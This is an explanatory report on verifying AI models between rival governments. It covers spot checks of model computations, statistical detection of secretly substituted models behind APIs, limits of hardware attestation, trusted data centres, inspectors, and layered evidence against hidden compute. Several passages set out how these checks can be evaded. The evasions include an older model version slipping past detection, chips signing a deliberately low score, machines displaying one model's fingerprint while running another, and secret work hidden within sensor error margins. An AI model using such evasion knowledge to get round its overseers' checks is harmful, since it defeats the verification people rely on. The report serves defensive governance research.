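Anchuri and colleagues propose a shortcut that takes milliseconds. The developer commits to a record of every intermediate value in the model's calculation. The tester picks a random path from the answer back to the question and checks only the values along it. In their experiments, this always exposed a substitute model that behaved very differently from the original. But the checked values reveal something about the model, so the shortcut lacks the secrecy that makes zero-knowledge proofs attractive. It might also miss a model whose developer had only weakened its safeguards, since that model would behave like the original most of the time.

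Two parties who run the same calculation can settle a dispute over the result if at least one of them is honest. They compare their work at the halfway point, find which half contains the first disagreement, and repeat the process within that half until they reach the step where they first disagree. For a calculation with a billion steps, this takes about 30 rounds. American and Chinese institutes could use this method for an open-weight model if they made both runs use the same random choices and rounding, since differences in these can make two honest runs disagree.

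### Detecting a substitute from its answers

Testers can sometimes detect a swapped model from its answers alone. Companies that host open-weight models can save money by secretly answering some requests with a cheaper model, and *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a way to catch them. The tester runs an authentic copy of the advertised model and calculates how unlikely each answer from the service would be if that copy had written it:

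z = Σ(s − H) / √V

Here s measures how unlikely each token was, H is the average s the model would produce at that point, and V is the total variance. A typical answer from the right model has a z near 0. Honest companies use different settings, which shift the z values of all answers together, so the method first corrects for that shift. It then counts the answers with a z above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than honest variation would explain.

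The researchers tested this method on 26 apparently honest services, and no service had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. Each check took 200 requests, which cost less than $0.16, and two to eight minutes on an AI chip. The table shows how often the method detected that another model was answering 10% of the requests meant for Qwen3.8-27B, an Alibaba model with 27 billion parameters.

| Substitute | Short answers, fixed settings | Longer answers, default settings |
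|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside company | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

The 0% detection rate is worrying for an agreement because the developer is best placed to swap a model, and an older version of the same model is an obvious substitute. Doubling the number of requests to 400 did not help. Even when the substitute answered a quarter of the requests, the method caught it only 7% of the time.

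Repeating a check helps if each check has some chance of catching the substitute. With a 33% detection rate per check, four independent checks would catch it about 80% of the time. But repetition also makes false alarms more likely. At 3.5%, the worst false alarm rate for short answers from Qwen services, the chance of at least one false alarm in four checks would be about 13%.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that also compares a service with an authentic copy. It is meant to detect compressed models, models retrained to be harmful, and complete substitutes, using requests that a company would not recognise as a test. In *API-TAIL*'s comparison, an adapted version of this method never detected 10% substitution, but this is weak evidence against it because the developers of a competing method ran the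 comparison.

Both methods need an authentic copy of the model. Americans could check whether a Chinese company's website is running the open-weight model it has published, but Chinese testers could not do the same for a closed American model. One possible solution is to keep an authentic copy of the American model in a protected chip. Testers could send the chip answers collected from the public service, and it would return only the result of the check.

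### Why a rival might reject a valid signature

A rival government has reason to doubt hardware security, given its record. Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's security technologies in 2020. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own protective technologies and those of its competitor AMD. The people who found these flaws had far smaller budgets than an intelligence agency.

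The country under inspection may own the building where the test takes place, and physical access to the machine makes an attack easier. Schnabl and colleagues rely on encrypted memory to defend against people who can tamper with the machine. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* finds that designers have favoured speed over resistance to physical attacks. That is a poor choice for an agreement between rivals, though it may suit a bank that rents computers from a reputable cloud company.

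Large models raise a further problem because they run on several chips at once. On Nvidia's recent multi-chip systems, a customer can use signed evidence to check the processor and the AI chips. However, *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that this evidence does not yet cover the program that manages the connections between these chips or the tables that direct the traffic.

One country would also have to trust the other's hardware. Baker and colleagues list Huawei among the companies that have developed or announced protected computing for AI chips, so the two sides could run the same test on both countries' chips, and each could trust the signature from its own. But Schnabl and colleagues point out that when several technologies are used, a flaw in any one of them can leak the model or the questions. Running the test twice would therefore make it harder to fake a score, but would also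 make theft easier. An American company would probably refuse to put its best model on a Huawei chip, even if that helped verification.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that verification methods that protect secrets do not yet exist "at governance grade". This seems fair, because the pilots show that two cooperative organisations can use the technology but did not test whether it could withstand an attack backed by a government's resources.

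Even an unforgeable signature would not show that the test was good, because the chip would also sign a deliberately low score.

### Trusted data centres and inspectors

The two governments could rely more on guards and inspectors and less on chips. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. One possibility is a data centre that both sides trust to run the agreed test and keep secrets from leaking.

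Baker and colleagues describe how each country could use its own people to guard against what it fears most. The testing country supplies, guards and operates the computers, so it knows they are running the right test. The country under inspection controls everything that leaves the building. It can block radio signals, search people for storage devices and limit the results to a few numbers. But somebody could still bribe a guard, and an American company whose model was being tested would have to load it onto computers supplied by China.

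People inside the data centre could also adapt the test as they went, but they would remember what they saw. Baker and colleagues mention AI testers as an alternative, because an AI's memory can be erased, but both governments would then have to trust the AI testers.

More simply, inspectors could watch a test in the company's own building. They could bring new requests on the day and see the answers, and the parameters would never leave the company. But the company would see the requests, so the inspectors could not safely use them again. The inspectors would also rely on the company's computers, which could display the fingerprint of one model while running another.

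If the inspectors' government had an authentic copy of a public model, regular checks through ordinary accounts could show whether the company had changed the model after the inspectors left. At *API-TAIL*'s prices, a weekly check of 200 requests would cost less than $9 a year and take a few hours of computing.

### Evidence from chips, computing use and staff

Even the most secure test of a declared model can't reveal a more dangerous model that a government is hiding. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six largely independent "layers" of evidence, which could be used alongside a test score.

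| Layer | Evidence it could provide | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what the chips ran | A state might break them, and flawed chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | The fastest connections are very hard to tap |
| Physical sensors | Power use and other signs of how hard the chips are working | Small projects can hide within the margin of error |
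| Whistleblower programmes | Reports of hidden models or faked tests | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Employees may lie convincingly |
| Intelligence gathering | Human sources, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The layers would be most useful together, because technical and human evidence can support each other. A government that wanted to fool the sensors would need engineers to do it, and any of them might reveal the deception.

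Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 AI chips for a 30-day month, or 7.2 million chip-hours. The company declares what it used them for, and inspectors check the declaration by rerunning random samples of that work on trusted computers. If the sensors show that the declared work accounts for all the computing, little is left for a secret project. But with a 5% margin of error, 360,000 chip-hours could go undetected, equal to 500 chips running all month. That would be too few to train a leading model in that time, but enough to run many copies of a finished one.

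Baker and colleagues designed most of their framework for work that uses thousands of chips over several months. It therefore suits an agreement to limit the training of large models better than a promise never to use a particular dangerous model, because running that model might take only a few chips.

Staff could provide evidence about smaller projects, as long as enough people knew about them. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's paper on the first Gemini models lists 1,254. Baker and colleagues warn that AI may reduce the number of people a project needs, leaving fewer who could report a violation.

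Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start at short notice because they need little new technology. The technical layers would take longer because engineers would have to build the devices, let experts try to break them, and manufacture and install them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. One of its proposals is to build special verification hardware and install it in data centres.

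In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version of a secure monitoring device in less than two years, then attach it to existing chips. In 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposed a gateway that would record a data centre's traffic without either side having to trust the other's AI chips, but it presented only a schematic design.
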